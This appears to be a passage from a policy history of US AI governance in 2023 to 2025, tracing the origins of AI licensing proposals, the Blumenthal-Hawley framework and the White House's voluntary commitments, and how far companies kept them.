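Shared funding may still have affected what the advocates were willing to ask for. Some supporters of a pause have complained that funders close to the companies avoid paying for public pause campaigns because they fear losing influence inside those companies. Such an effect would be hard to detect because it would consist of campaigns that never happened. Shared funding could also help explain why the pause letter was so different from the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, which did not call for chief executives to stop doing anything. But the center also kept the statement vague so that experts who disagreed about policy could sign it.

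### Critics who opposed both groups

Many of the companies' critics disliked the safety advocates too. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender attacked the extinction statement, Altman's testimony and the "toothless" voluntary commitments in one Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wanted officials to deal with wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and fake pornography, and urged regulators not to fall for what they called a "maneuver." Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, also criticized both groups.

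Hanna and Bender's opposition shows that a person could distrust OpenAI without joining the campaign against extinction. It is weaker evidence that the executives and the safety advocates were separate, because they treated the two groups as parts of the same effort. They overstated this by describing the statement's signatories as hundreds of industry leaders, when the list also included many professors. Andreessen, who wanted far less regulation than Hanna and Bender did, also grouped the executives and advocates together. People who worry about extinction may disagree badly about what to do, but they will look like one side to anyone who thinks extinction is a distraction.

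### How far the network undermines the comparison

The ties between executives and advocates matter most for explaining why officials began to worry about catastrophe. Some of the company leaders and outside experts who signed the extinction statement had been reading and advising one another for years, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Officials may have found it persuasive anyway, perhaps because they did not know about these connections and took the signers' views to be independent. If so, the statement's influence should be credited to the whole network, and dividing it between Altman and the Center for AI Safety would be mostly guesswork.

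The ties matter much less for explaining what officials decided to do. Altman could reach senators without Open Philanthropy, and the Future of Life Institute could make news without OpenAI's support. The companies and the pause campaign also asked for different things, despite having a common funder. The White House collected voluntary promises while training continued, which the companies could accept but the pause campaign thought inadequate.

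## Where the licensing proposal came from

Licensing is the easiest idea to trace among those that reached the Senate in 2023. Many people told lawmakers that AI was dangerous, but far fewer proposed requiring companies to get government permission to build it, and some of those who did left dated documents. If the idea came from company executives, it should appear first with Altman, but if it came from advocates, their papers and emails should contain earlier versions.

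### How a license would work

In a full version of licensing, a company that wants to build a model more powerful than GPT-4 first works out whether the model will exceed a threshold set by law. If so, it applies to a federal agency for a license, shows that it can protect the model from theft, and trains it. It then tests the model for dangerous abilities, lets outside auditors check the results, and asks the agency for permission to release it. The agency can later take the license away if the company breaks the rules.

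Lawmakers could base the licensing threshold on computing power or on capability. When Senator Jon Ossoff raised this on 16 May, Altman said that computing power would be easiest, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, though the number would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred to require a license for any model with certain capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Capability is closer to what people fear, but nobody can measure it before a model exists. An agency that wants to approve training in advance therefore needs a substitute such as computing power, which companies already have to plan beforehand.

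Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, discuss one license for releasing a model widely and another for developing it. A release license is more like those common in other high-risk industries. But thieves could steal a model or an employee could leak it before its release, so *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests a development license might be a useful addition. To get one, a company might have to prove that its security is good enough and assess the risks before each new training run.

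### Three plans at one hearing

In his opening statement, Altman said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing. He was more specific when Senator John Kennedy demanded two or three reforms from each witness. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could withdraw the license. He wanted safety standards that required a model to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release. He also wanted audits by independent experts, so that the public would not have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

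Altman did not think existing models needed any of this. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had in mind the much more powerful systems that might come as companies approached artificial general intelligence.

Gary Marcus modeled his plan on the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews new drugs before companies can sell them. A developer would have to argue that its product's benefits outweighed its harms, and qualified outsiders would check the argument. An agency would keep monitoring the product after release and could recall it. Marcus also asked for more money for safety research. He cared more about how many people used a model than about how powerful it was. He thought a company could release a system to a million people, or even ten million, but should not reach 100 million without outside review.

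IBM's Christina Montgomery described her company's plan for "precision regulation," which would regulate only the uses of AI. Congress would define the riskiest uses, and companies would have to assess how their systems affected people in those settings, including by testing for bias. Hirono doubted that this would be enough, because a person can ask the same tool for a joke or for help with election fraud. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) still call the choice between regulating models and regulating uses a key debate, and propose regulating large developers instead.

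### Versions from before the hearing

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, proposed licensing before Altman did that spring. On 17 April, he published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), a list of measures that he thought would reduce the risk of catastrophe. He wanted the government to "require a license to develop frontier AI models," and another license for anyone assembling a large cluster of advanced chips. He was giving his own opinions, not his employer's, and added that none of the ideas were original to him and that experts had begun to draft details for most of them. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) reprinted the list the same month, so anyone in Washington could have read it well before Altman testified.

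Two days after Muehlhauser published his list, Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND who had worked in the Biden White House, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations founded by eBay's creator. The proposal was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. Alstott said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Politico revealed the email that October in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. RAND's spokesman confirmed the email's contents and explained that the document was not yet final.

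This is good evidence that the idea reached Congress almost four weeks before the hearing, because the email has a date and Alstott's employer vouched for its contents. It is much weaker evidence that the idea persuaded anyone. The figure of 40 comes from Alstott, and Politico did not identify any staffer who acted on the proposal.

Staffers seem to have wanted this kind of help. In *Speaking to Congressional Staffers About AI Risk*, an advocate recalls that many of them asked for draft legislation, preferably something short that already looked like a bill. A detailed proposal would have suited them better than a warning about extinction. But the advocate thought the meetings had mostly just made AI a higher priority for the staffers.

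RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had testified to another Senate committee on 8 March. In that testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny 2023), he asked officials to consider a regulatory framework and to think about tracking the powerful hardware that AI needs. He did not ask for licenses then, but he did later in the year, in testimony quoted in *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on how the government might approve frontier models. Matheny may have changed his mind after March or thought licensing was too much to ask for so early.

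Some lawmakers had also suggested similar ideas before the hearing. Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns against regulation, noted in *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*, written the week of the hearing, that Lindsey Graham had recently floated a similar license at a separate Judiciary hearing. Senator Peter Welch had proposed a new regulator for digital platforms in 2022, while still in the House. According to the law firm Pillsbury, he and Senator Michael Bennet reintroduced that bill two days after Altman testified.

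Licensing is an old way to control dangerous things, so a senator could have thought of it without a think tank or a chief executive suggesting it. Graham reached the idea by analogy with nuclear power plants. The April proposals added the more technical ideas that the government should license the training of a model and use computing power or general capability to decide which models need a license.

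### Whether OpenAI borrowed the plan

No public evidence shows that Altman had seen Muehlhauser's list or Alstott's proposal. He told Graham that OpenAI had already "been calling for this," and the company's researchers could have thought of licensing on their own. The day after the hearing, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security said that Altman's position was consistent with other expert assessments (CNAS, 2023). Specialists evidently knew of the idea by then, which makes it harder to say who took it from whom.

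One part of the plan, independent evaluation of frontier models, does have a visible common source in a test that OpenAI and an outside nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, had already run together. Muehlhauser wanted independent auditors to evaluate the models, and he cited two pages of OpenAI's GPT-4 safety report as an illustration. In his written testimony, Altman cited one of the same pages when he described how the nonprofit had checked whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own.

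*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, shows how closely researchers from the two groups were working together by then. Seven of its 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an employer or affiliation, four of them OpenAI, and an eighth had done the work as an OpenAI contractor. Others came from universities and research groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anderljung and colleagues thanked Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky and Anthropic's Jack Clark for their comments. Neither Alstott nor Matheny is listed as an author or thanked.

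The paper came out too late to be Altman's source. But its authors had held a workshop on an earlier draft, and a paper with 24 authors usually takes months to write, so some OpenAI staff were probably discussing licensing with outside researchers by the time he testified. If so, Altman may have got the idea from his own employees, who had developed it partly with people outside the company.

This paper is the closest thing to a joint policy draft by the companies and outsiders, and it is some of the best evidence for the coalition explanation. But its authors were mostly researchers, not executives or campaigners, and they noted that being listed did not mean that a person or their employer endorsed every claim. They were also more cautious about licensing than Altman. They wanted the government to set safety standards and make developers report what they were building, and they treated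 licenses as one way to enforce the standards.

### From the hearing to the framework

Pillsbury named four senators who supported a new AI agency at the hearing: Graham, Welch, Dick Durbin and Cory Booker. None of them sat on the subcommittee. Its two leaders, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who later wrote the framework, were more doubtful. Hawley said that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that companies would "run circles" around an agency that lacked enough money and scientific expertise.

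By 8 September Senators Blumenthal and Hawley were both proposing licenses and an independent body to issue them. The text from Blumenthal's office also addresses their earlier objections by letting victims sue, as Hawley wanted, and setting strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. The rest can be compared with Muehlhauser's list and Altman's testimony, but not with Alstott's proposal, because Politico quoted too little of it.

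| | Muehlhauser, April | Altman, May | Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a license | Developers of frontier models and owners of large chip clusters | Developers of models above a capability threshold | Developers of models like GPT-4, or of models for high-risk uses |
| Safety tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who audits | An independent auditor | Independent experts | The oversight body |
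| Reports of accidents and other incidents | Yes | Not in his plan | Yes |
| Export controls on AI models | Yes | Not in his plan | Yes |
| Disclosure about training data | Not on his list | Not in his plan | Yes |

The framework is closer to Muehlhauser's list than to Altman's plan, but this does not prove that the senators' staff used the list. They could have taken incident reporting from aviation, where it is normal, and export limits from the government's restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, in place since October 2022. The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework* quotes Daniel Colson, who ran an AI policy institute, calling licensing, liability and limits on international transfers three of safety advocates' most important objectives. The framework included all three, but Hawley had wanted liability since at least May, so the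 overlap partly reflects senators and advocates wanting the same things for different reasons.

The framework also differed from Altman's plan in ways that OpenAI was unlikely to welcome. It named GPT-4 as an example, so it would have covered a model the company was already selling, whereas Altman had wanted licenses for future systems. Silicon Republic's *What you need to know about the Sam Altman hearing* (2023) reported that he had not proposed requiring companies to disclose their training data. Marcus had asked for this requirement at the hearing, and the senators included it. They also covered risky uses such as facial recognition, which is closer to IBM's approach.

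Other people had time to influence the senators over the summer. CSET's executive director told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. Yoshua Bengio called for licensing before Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July. Blumenthal's office also had a fellow who had worked at OpenAI and whose fellowship Open Philanthropy funded. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not tell Politico whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan, but said the senator made his own decisions. Even if the fellow did work on it, it would be hard to tell whether to attribute the influence to the advocates or to OpenAI.

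Advocates were therefore circulating a licensing proposal in Congress before Altman made the idea famous. That weakens the claim that he introduced it, but it doesn't show that the advocates persuaded anyone, since staffers may not have read the proposal. Altman's testimony may not have persuaded the senators either, as Blumenthal and Hawley both had doubts after listening to him for most of a morning. Finding out what changed their position would require drafts of the framework or accounts from the staff who wrote it.

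### Who would have gained from licenses

Like Marietje Schaake, Deborah Raji thought licensing would protect the leading companies. She told Politico that only some companies would be able to meet the requirements, so licenses would entrench existing monopolies. Americans for Prosperity agreed that the cost of complying would hinder competition, and worried that it would also help China catch up.

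Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued the opposite. He said rules for frontier models would put costs on companies with vast resources but not on start-ups, because start-ups were building less dangerous systems.

Much of this dispute depends on how much computing power a developer can use before it needs a license. Suppose a license costs $10 million to obtain. A developer using $1 billion worth of computing power, Muehlhauser's example of a threshold for export controls, could easily afford it. A start-up with $20 million could not, but with the threshold that high it would not need a license. Levine's argument works well for such a rule but badly for the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which had no such threshold and would have applied to a small company selling facial recognition.

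Even a high threshold could protect the leading companies from start-ups trying to catch up. Altman acknowledged this danger at the hearing when he warned against burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He also told Booker that having only a few companies at the frontier had some benefits, since the government would have fewer to watch. A regulator might well agree, which is one reason to take Raji's objection seriously.

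Jack Clark opposed licensing in June, saying that it "looks like picking winners." Anthropic, which he had co-founded, would probably have been one of the winners, so his opposition is hard to explain as self-interest, unless he expected OpenAI to benefit more. It is also evidence that people close to Anthropic were not all working toward the same rule. Muehlhauser, who sat on the company's board, had publicly supported licenses two months earlier, and in September Matheny, another supporter, joined the trust that helps govern the company.

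### Why it did not become law

After the framework came out, advocates supported it. The Future of Life Institute and the youth organization Encode Justice called for a similar system in *Licensing For A Better Future* (2023), and the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* urged lawmakers to write the framework's licensing provisions into law. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

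Congress did not pass a licensing law. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed the framework as proposed but not enacted after AGORA collected its text in September 2024. Opposition from both the industry's critics and its defenders probably made passage less likely, and Congress passed hardly any AI laws in 2023.

The proposal was also unfinished. The day after Altman testified, the CNAS fellow had asked what measurements would decide which companies needed a license, and who would be liable once outsiders had modified an open model. The framework answered neither question. As late as August 2024, *Certified Safe* found that nobody had both published a comprehensive plan for approving frontier models and assessed whether it would work.

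Some ideas from the licensing debate appeared in the October executive order. In a July paper, Anderljung and colleagues had suggested that regulators could start with models trained using more than about 10²⁶ operations, perhaps more than any developer had yet used. The order used the same number, and its three examples of dangerous abilities were among the paper's four. The match suggests that the order's drafters knew the paper or had talked to people who did, though a round number alone is weak evidence. In his written testimony, Altman had asked for "licensing or registration," and the order's reporting duty was much closer to registration.

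## Who wrote the July 2023 voluntary commitments

Licensing stayed a proposal, but on 21 July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their AI models, protect them from theft and label some of their output. Company executives were more likely to have shaped this than any other federal decision that year, because signing was voluntary and each company could refuse any sentence it disliked. But that veto doesn't show that the companies came up with the commitments. No drafts seem to be public, so the evidence of who wrote them is limited to officials' accounts, a few dates and the final wording.

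### From the May meeting to the signing

The White House acted first. Its 4 May meeting with four chief executives focused mainly on openness, evaluation and security, all of which later appeared in the commitments. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Politico's profile of Bruce Reed, officials told the four men to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry. The White House account of the meeting does not include this request, only the chief executives' agreement to keep talking. Politico did not name its source for the request, but Reed is a likely one because he attended the meeting and gave two interviews for the profile.

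If Politico is right, the White House decided there would be some kind of rules and let the companies make the first suggestions. Reed's office then worked with them on a list of what they might agree to. On 9 June the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told the podcast Pod Save America that companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now." Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reported that officials had chosen a voluntary approach partly because they feared regulation would take too long.

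After the May meeting, the companies requested another meeting on cybersecurity threats and best practices, which the White House hosted, according to its fact sheet of 21 July. The fact sheet gives no date or list of participants for that meeting. It names 20 governments that officials consulted about the commitments, including those of Britain, Japan and India, but does not show what any of them changed.

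Barack Obama became involved in June, when he and Biden discussed AI by phone. Biden then asked him to advise the White House staff. Aides to both men told NBC News that Obama was particularly helpful in preparing companies to accept tests of their models before release. He also urged industry leaders to think about bias, discrimination and the reliability of information, as well as national security. Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order* reported that Obama also met congressional leaders, including Chuck Schumer.

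Obama probably didn't introduce the idea of testing. Evaluation was on the 4 May agenda, and OpenAI had already let an outside nonprofit test GPT-4. Zients was also talking about the commitments by 9 June, perhaps before Obama and Biden spoke. Obama may have made reluctant companies more willing, or broadened the list of risks, but the only people who say so worked for him or for Biden, and they did not name the executives he persuaded.

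Three of the seven signatories, Amazon, Inflection and Meta, had not been at the May meeting. Of the four executives who had attended in May, only Dario Amodei of Anthropic was on the guest list for the signing. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google sent other senior people. Administration officials later responded to the complaint that the commitments were toothless by saying they were what was possible in a month, though the work had taken eleven weeks.

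Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) called the commitments the product of "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying." The phrase more naturally suggests that companies lobbied the government, but the reporters may have meant that the White House lobbied the companies, since the next sentence describes Biden and Harris warning executives about their responsibilities.

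On 12 September eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action. Apple signed in July 2024. These later signatories accepted essentially the same promises as the first seven, so they probably had little to do with writing them.

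### What the companies promised

The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. In the first and most detailed, companies agreed to have their own staff and independent experts test major new models before release. They agreed to give significant attention to five areas: whether a model makes it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons; whether it helps people find and exploit security flaws; what it can do when connected to tools or physical systems; whether it can copy itself; and whether it is biased or discriminates.

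The second commitment was to work toward sharing information about risks with governments and other companies, through a forum that could also develop common standards. The third was to protect model weights by limiting access to employees who needed it, storing unreleased weights securely, and setting up programs to detect insiders who might steal them. The fourth was to reward outsiders who reported flaws, for example with payments called "bug bounties."

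The other four commitments were meant to earn public trust. Companies would develop watermarks or other ways to identify sound and images made by AI, publish reports on what new models could do and where they failed, research social harms, and use AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

One large exception was that commitments referring to particular models applied only to future models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. On the day the companies signed, those promises covered no product that anyone could use. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the September version instead covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best one. Without this change, the promises would have meant little for companies like Adobe and Salesforce, which might never build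 the most powerful model in the world.

The table separates what is documented about the origin of each commitment from what is only a reasonable guess.

| Commitment | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | On the agenda on 4 May; OpenAI already did it; Obama encouraged it | Outside researchers supplied some of the dangers to test for |
| Share information about risks | Openness with policymakers was on the agenda on 4 May | The companies preferred a forum they could run themselves |
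| Protect model weights | Security was on the agenda on 4 May; the companies asked for a cybersecurity meeting | Researchers' fears about stolen models influenced the details |
| Reward people who report flaws | The text allows companies to extend their existing bug bounties | The companies suggested it |
| Label AI-made sound and images | Reed feared that AI would make it hard to tell what is real | Officials asked for it |
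| Publish reports on new models | Openness with the public was on the agenda on 4 May; OpenAI had published a safety report on GPT-4 | The companies offered what they already did |
| Research bias, discrimination and privacy | The government's 2022 Blueprint covered all three; Obama raised bias with executives | Officials asked for it |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | Reed said Biden saw AI's potential for weather forecasting and cancer care | Both sides wanted some good news in the document |

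The documented facts mostly show who had raised a subject or was already working on it. They do not show who wrote a particular sentence, and for several commitments they point to both the companies and the government.

### Ideas from outside researchers

The test for whether a model can copy itself is the part of the text easiest to connect with the safety advocates. An official worried about fraud, or an executive trying to please the president, probably wouldn't think of it. Researchers concerned about losing control of AI had discussed the danger for years, and Altman had proposed a similar test to senators in May.

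Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that a year later two of the signatories, Microsoft and Meta, still did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous hacking, which might be a first step toward replication. It would be odd for either company to have proposed a test that it then didn't run, so the idea more likely came from OpenAI, Anthropic or an official who had been listening to safety researchers. Outside researchers therefore probably influenced the commitments, perhaps by first convincing people inside the companies.

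The commitments' coverage of biological weapons is weaker evidence of the advocates' influence. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had been at the May meeting, and his staff would almost certainly have thought about weapons without an open letter. Politico reported that at a Cabinet meeting that summer someone asked ChatGPT to make a bioweapon, and it couldn't.

Three groups had reasons to want model weights protected. Researchers feared that thieves would get hold of a dangerous model, officials feared Chinese espionage, and the companies wanted to keep their property. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of comments by researchers at the Washington think tank, Tim Fist noted that training a frontier system cost tens of millions of dollars. Any one of the three groups may have been enough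 to get the protection of model weights into the commitments.

Fist also connected the document's focus on future frontier models with the July paper on frontier AI regulation. Two of the paper's authors worked at CNAS, but others worked at companies, and Altman had also wanted licenses only for future systems. The exception for existing models was convenient for the companies, regardless of who suggested it.

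Other omissions were also convenient. The labeling commitment covered sound and images but not text, although the most powerful systems of the time mainly produced text. Another CNAS researcher, Caleb Withers, called this a missed opportunity, while acknowledging that people can defeat a text watermark by paraphrasing. The commitment to protect model weights from theft did not stop a company from publishing them. Meta had released its Llama 2 model that week, and Paul Scharre of CNAS pointed out that an uncensored version of one variant appeared online a day later. He called the freedom to publish weights "a gaping hole." Meta would probably not have signed a commitment against publishing them.

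Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) listed other subjects on which the companies had made no commitments: privacy rights, openness about training data, payment for copyrighted work, and jobs. The White House's account of the May meeting had named privacy and jobs as risks. Officials may have been saving these subjects for the executive order, which covered workers' rights and privacy. But the omissions also suggest that a commitment was unlikely to get into the text if it would have cost the companies much money.

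### Avoiding a law or acting without Congress

On one reading, the companies offered weak promises to forestall real regulation. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a reprint of a New York Times report, best supports this reading. Experts told the reporters that the companies were already doing most of what they promised. The reporters called the rules "largely the lowest common denominator" and said the companies agreed to them partly to forestall or shape legislation. Axios warned that the commitments could become an excuse for moving slowly on tougher bills.

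If the companies hoped to prevent further action, they only partly succeeded. The Blumenthal-Hawley licensing plan came out seven weeks after they signed, and the October executive order made some of the voluntary testing and security reports legally required. Congress did not legislate, but it had plenty of other reasons not to. The New York Times reporters thought the agreement was unlikely to slow efforts to legislate.

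Microsoft's behavior doesn't fit this reading very well either. On the day of the signing, its president, Brad Smith, said the company also supported licensing, a national registry of high-risk systems, and rules requiring AI providers to know who their customers are. Supporting a law that Congress may never pass commits a company to little, but a company that wanted the commitments to be the end of the matter had no need to list stricter measures publicly.

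The other reading is that the White House got what it could without Congress. Politico traced this approach to the failure of a national privacy bill in 2022, which persuaded people that Congress could not keep up with the internet and moved technology policy toward the White House. Reed had helped negotiate California's 2018 privacy law by looking for small areas of agreement between campaigners and companies, and he seems to have used the same method here. Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) quotes Zients on "pulling every lever of the federal government" while working with Congress on legislation.

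The official text supports this second reading. It calls the promises "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies agreed to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. That agreement would be odd if the aim was to argue that regulations were unnecessary, though it also reassured the companies that they would not face two overlapping sets of rules.

"Extracted" is too strong a word for what the White House did, because it had few ways to put pressure on the companies. Michigan Public (2023) noted that there was no exact plan for holding them to their promises. Officials also knew much less about the technology than the firms did. The president's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, told Axios that the government had no way to know whether a given AI product was safe, and called this "a bad place to be in." The administration could therefore insist on having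 some rules, but it needed the companies' help to write them.

Both readings are therefore partly right. The White House wanted promises before any company is known to have offered them, and it would probably have issued an executive order even if the companies had refused. The companies had much more influence over the content, especially what it left out.

### What advocates said at the time

Scharre called the commitments "a valuable first step" but said they had to lead to binding regulations. His colleague Fist thought the seven signatures were meaningful because the signatories included most of the companies able to build frontier systems. He wanted a way for companies to prove they had kept their promises, particularly on security, where doing something on paper is very different from doing it well. Michael Depp, also of CNAS, complained that the administration had so far produced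 mostly nonbinding statements.

Others, including Anthony Aguirre, were less welcoming. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023) quoted James Steyer, who ran the children's media group Common Sense Media, saying that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Steyer had once hired Reed, the White House's main negotiator, and written an essay with him attacking Silicon Valley, so the White House had not won over even a close ally of Reed's. Paul Barrett of New York University pointed out that nobody could enforce the commitments and asked Congress to legislate.

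These critics mostly accepted the subjects the text covered, but they wanted to add proof and penalties. The advocates seem to have had almost no influence on those points.

### What the promises cost the companies

The study by Wang and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to find out whether the companies kept the eight commitments. It uses wording from the White House document to divide them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a program to detect insider threats. The researchers answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 companies, using only material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

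Two of the researchers judged every case independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 percent. The whole team then settled the disagreements. Since companies earned about half the available points, two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording. It is hard to say, for instance, what counts as "protecting children."

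The average company scored 53 percent. Among the seven July signatories, OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon and Meta 67 each, and Inflection 37. Apple, which signed last, had the lowest score, at 13 percent. The July group averaged 69 percent and the September group 45.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies that signed in July scored higher because the commitments were closer to how they already worked. This would make sense if those companies had helped write the commitments. But the July group also included most of the richest developers, which could afford large safety teams and publish a lot about them. Inflection also signed in July but scored below the September average.

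The scores for individual commitments are better evidence of how much each one demanded of the companies. The seven July signatories averaged 100 percent on labeling, about 75 percent on both sharing information and public reporting, 57 percent on testing and 38 percent on protecting model weights. The researchers gave full marks on labeling to companies that made no sound or image models, which makes the perfect score less impressive. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models could do, which they would want to tell customers anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger on the list.

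The low score on weights may partly reflect secrecy. A company that protects its models well has good reason not to publish how, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The study gives two averages for all 16 companies on the weights commitment, 17 percent and 22.9 percent, because its text counts Palantir among the companies scoring zero while its tables give Palantir full marks. The discrepancy does not affect the July signatories.

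A more serious limitation is that the study has no scores from before July 2023, so a company could earn most of its points by continuing what it was already doing. It could also have changed its behavior because of the executive order, or because of further safety promises it made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Wang and colleagues wanted companies to publish progress reports partly because nobody can tell what those companies would have done without the commitments.

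The companies reported some changes after they signed. In Miller (2024), *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, Microsoft said it had automatically attached origin information to images made with DALL-E 3 since late 2023, and Amazon said it watermarked all images from its Titan generator. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said the companies had kept their promise to publish test results with major new systems, and that the agreements had given the government much-needed information. He was defending his own administration's policy, but the information was still a gain for officials who had admitted they could not judge the products themselves.

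The promises were weakest where keeping them would have been inconvenient. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, and that Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's excluded some important ones, such as ways around a chatbot's safeguards. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for its bounties, so either the program had improved or they used an easier standard. Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. According to a whistleblower, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

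The commitments did not require any company to stop training, delay a release or ask permission. The main costs of complying were testing, security and paperwork. OpenAI and Anthropic were already paying for much of this, so they gave up very little by signing. Meta and Microsoft could have faced higher costs if they had run all the tests they promised, but the document set no penalty for skipping some.

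## What happened when only one group was pressing

In 2023 nearly every suspected cause of federal action was present at once. Some of these causes were missing or weaker from 2015 to 2022, in 2025 and in 2026, so comparing those years with 2023 provides a rough check on which ones mattered.

### Before 2023

Advocates were warning about advanced AI long before ChatGPT was released. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that thousands of people eventually signed, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind. Over the next eight years, neither Congress nor any president placed duties on American companies for building powerful general-purpose models. Trump's first-term AI orders dealt mainly with research, American leadership and the government's own use of AI.

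Eight years of warnings were therefore not enough by themselves. But the advocates got some of what they wanted. The 2015 letter had called for more research on making AI safe and beneficial, not for rules, and its research agenda reached the federal plan of 2016. The advocates made no public demand as large as the pause until 2023, so this period doesn't show how officials would have responded to one.

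The advocates were not entirely alone, either. Altman had called for regulation in his 2015 blog post, and Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, did the same at a meeting of state governors in 2017. But neither man campaigned in Congress at the time, as Altman did in 2023, and neither had a product that a senator could try. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, at first to developers on a waiting list.

The strongest federal measure of the period came less than two months before ChatGPT's release, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The rule affected who could train frontier models, but it mainly targeted China's military, not the dangers in the 2015 letter. The federal government could evidently act forcefully on AI without a popular chatbot if officials saw a threat from a foreign rival.

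### Altman's change of position in 2025

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to Congress for the first time in two years. In 2023 he had suggested licensing, but this time he called a similar idea "disastrous," according to two summaries that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. In one summary, the idea was to require developers to vet their own systems before release, while in the other it was to require them to get government approval. Government approval is closer to licensing, so rejecting it would be the clearer reversal.

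When a senator asked whether having no rules would work for him, Altman answered that "some policy is good," but that he had become more afraid of it going too far. He said of having NIST set standards, "I don't think we need it." Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that he hardly mentioned safety, which had come up dozens of times in his 2023 testimony. By the previous summer, half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left.

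Federal policy also turned toward growth. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed an order to speed up AI development. The Information reported that when Trump asked David Sacks, the investor he had made his AI adviser, whether it would put the country at the forefront, Sacks replied, "Absolutely." In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety." Fortune (2025) described the July launch of the administration's AI Action Plan as a victory lap for "accelerationists," people who want AI development to go as fast as possible.

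Under Trump, the Commerce Department renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute instead of closing it, and companies kept giving it models to test. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) therefore slightly overstated the change when it concluded that the administration spent its first year dismantling every meaningful safety effort Biden had built.

The advocates were still pressing in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public supported it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, signed it. Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025) reported that he was also attacking the White House's alliance with technology companies, though mostly over jobs.

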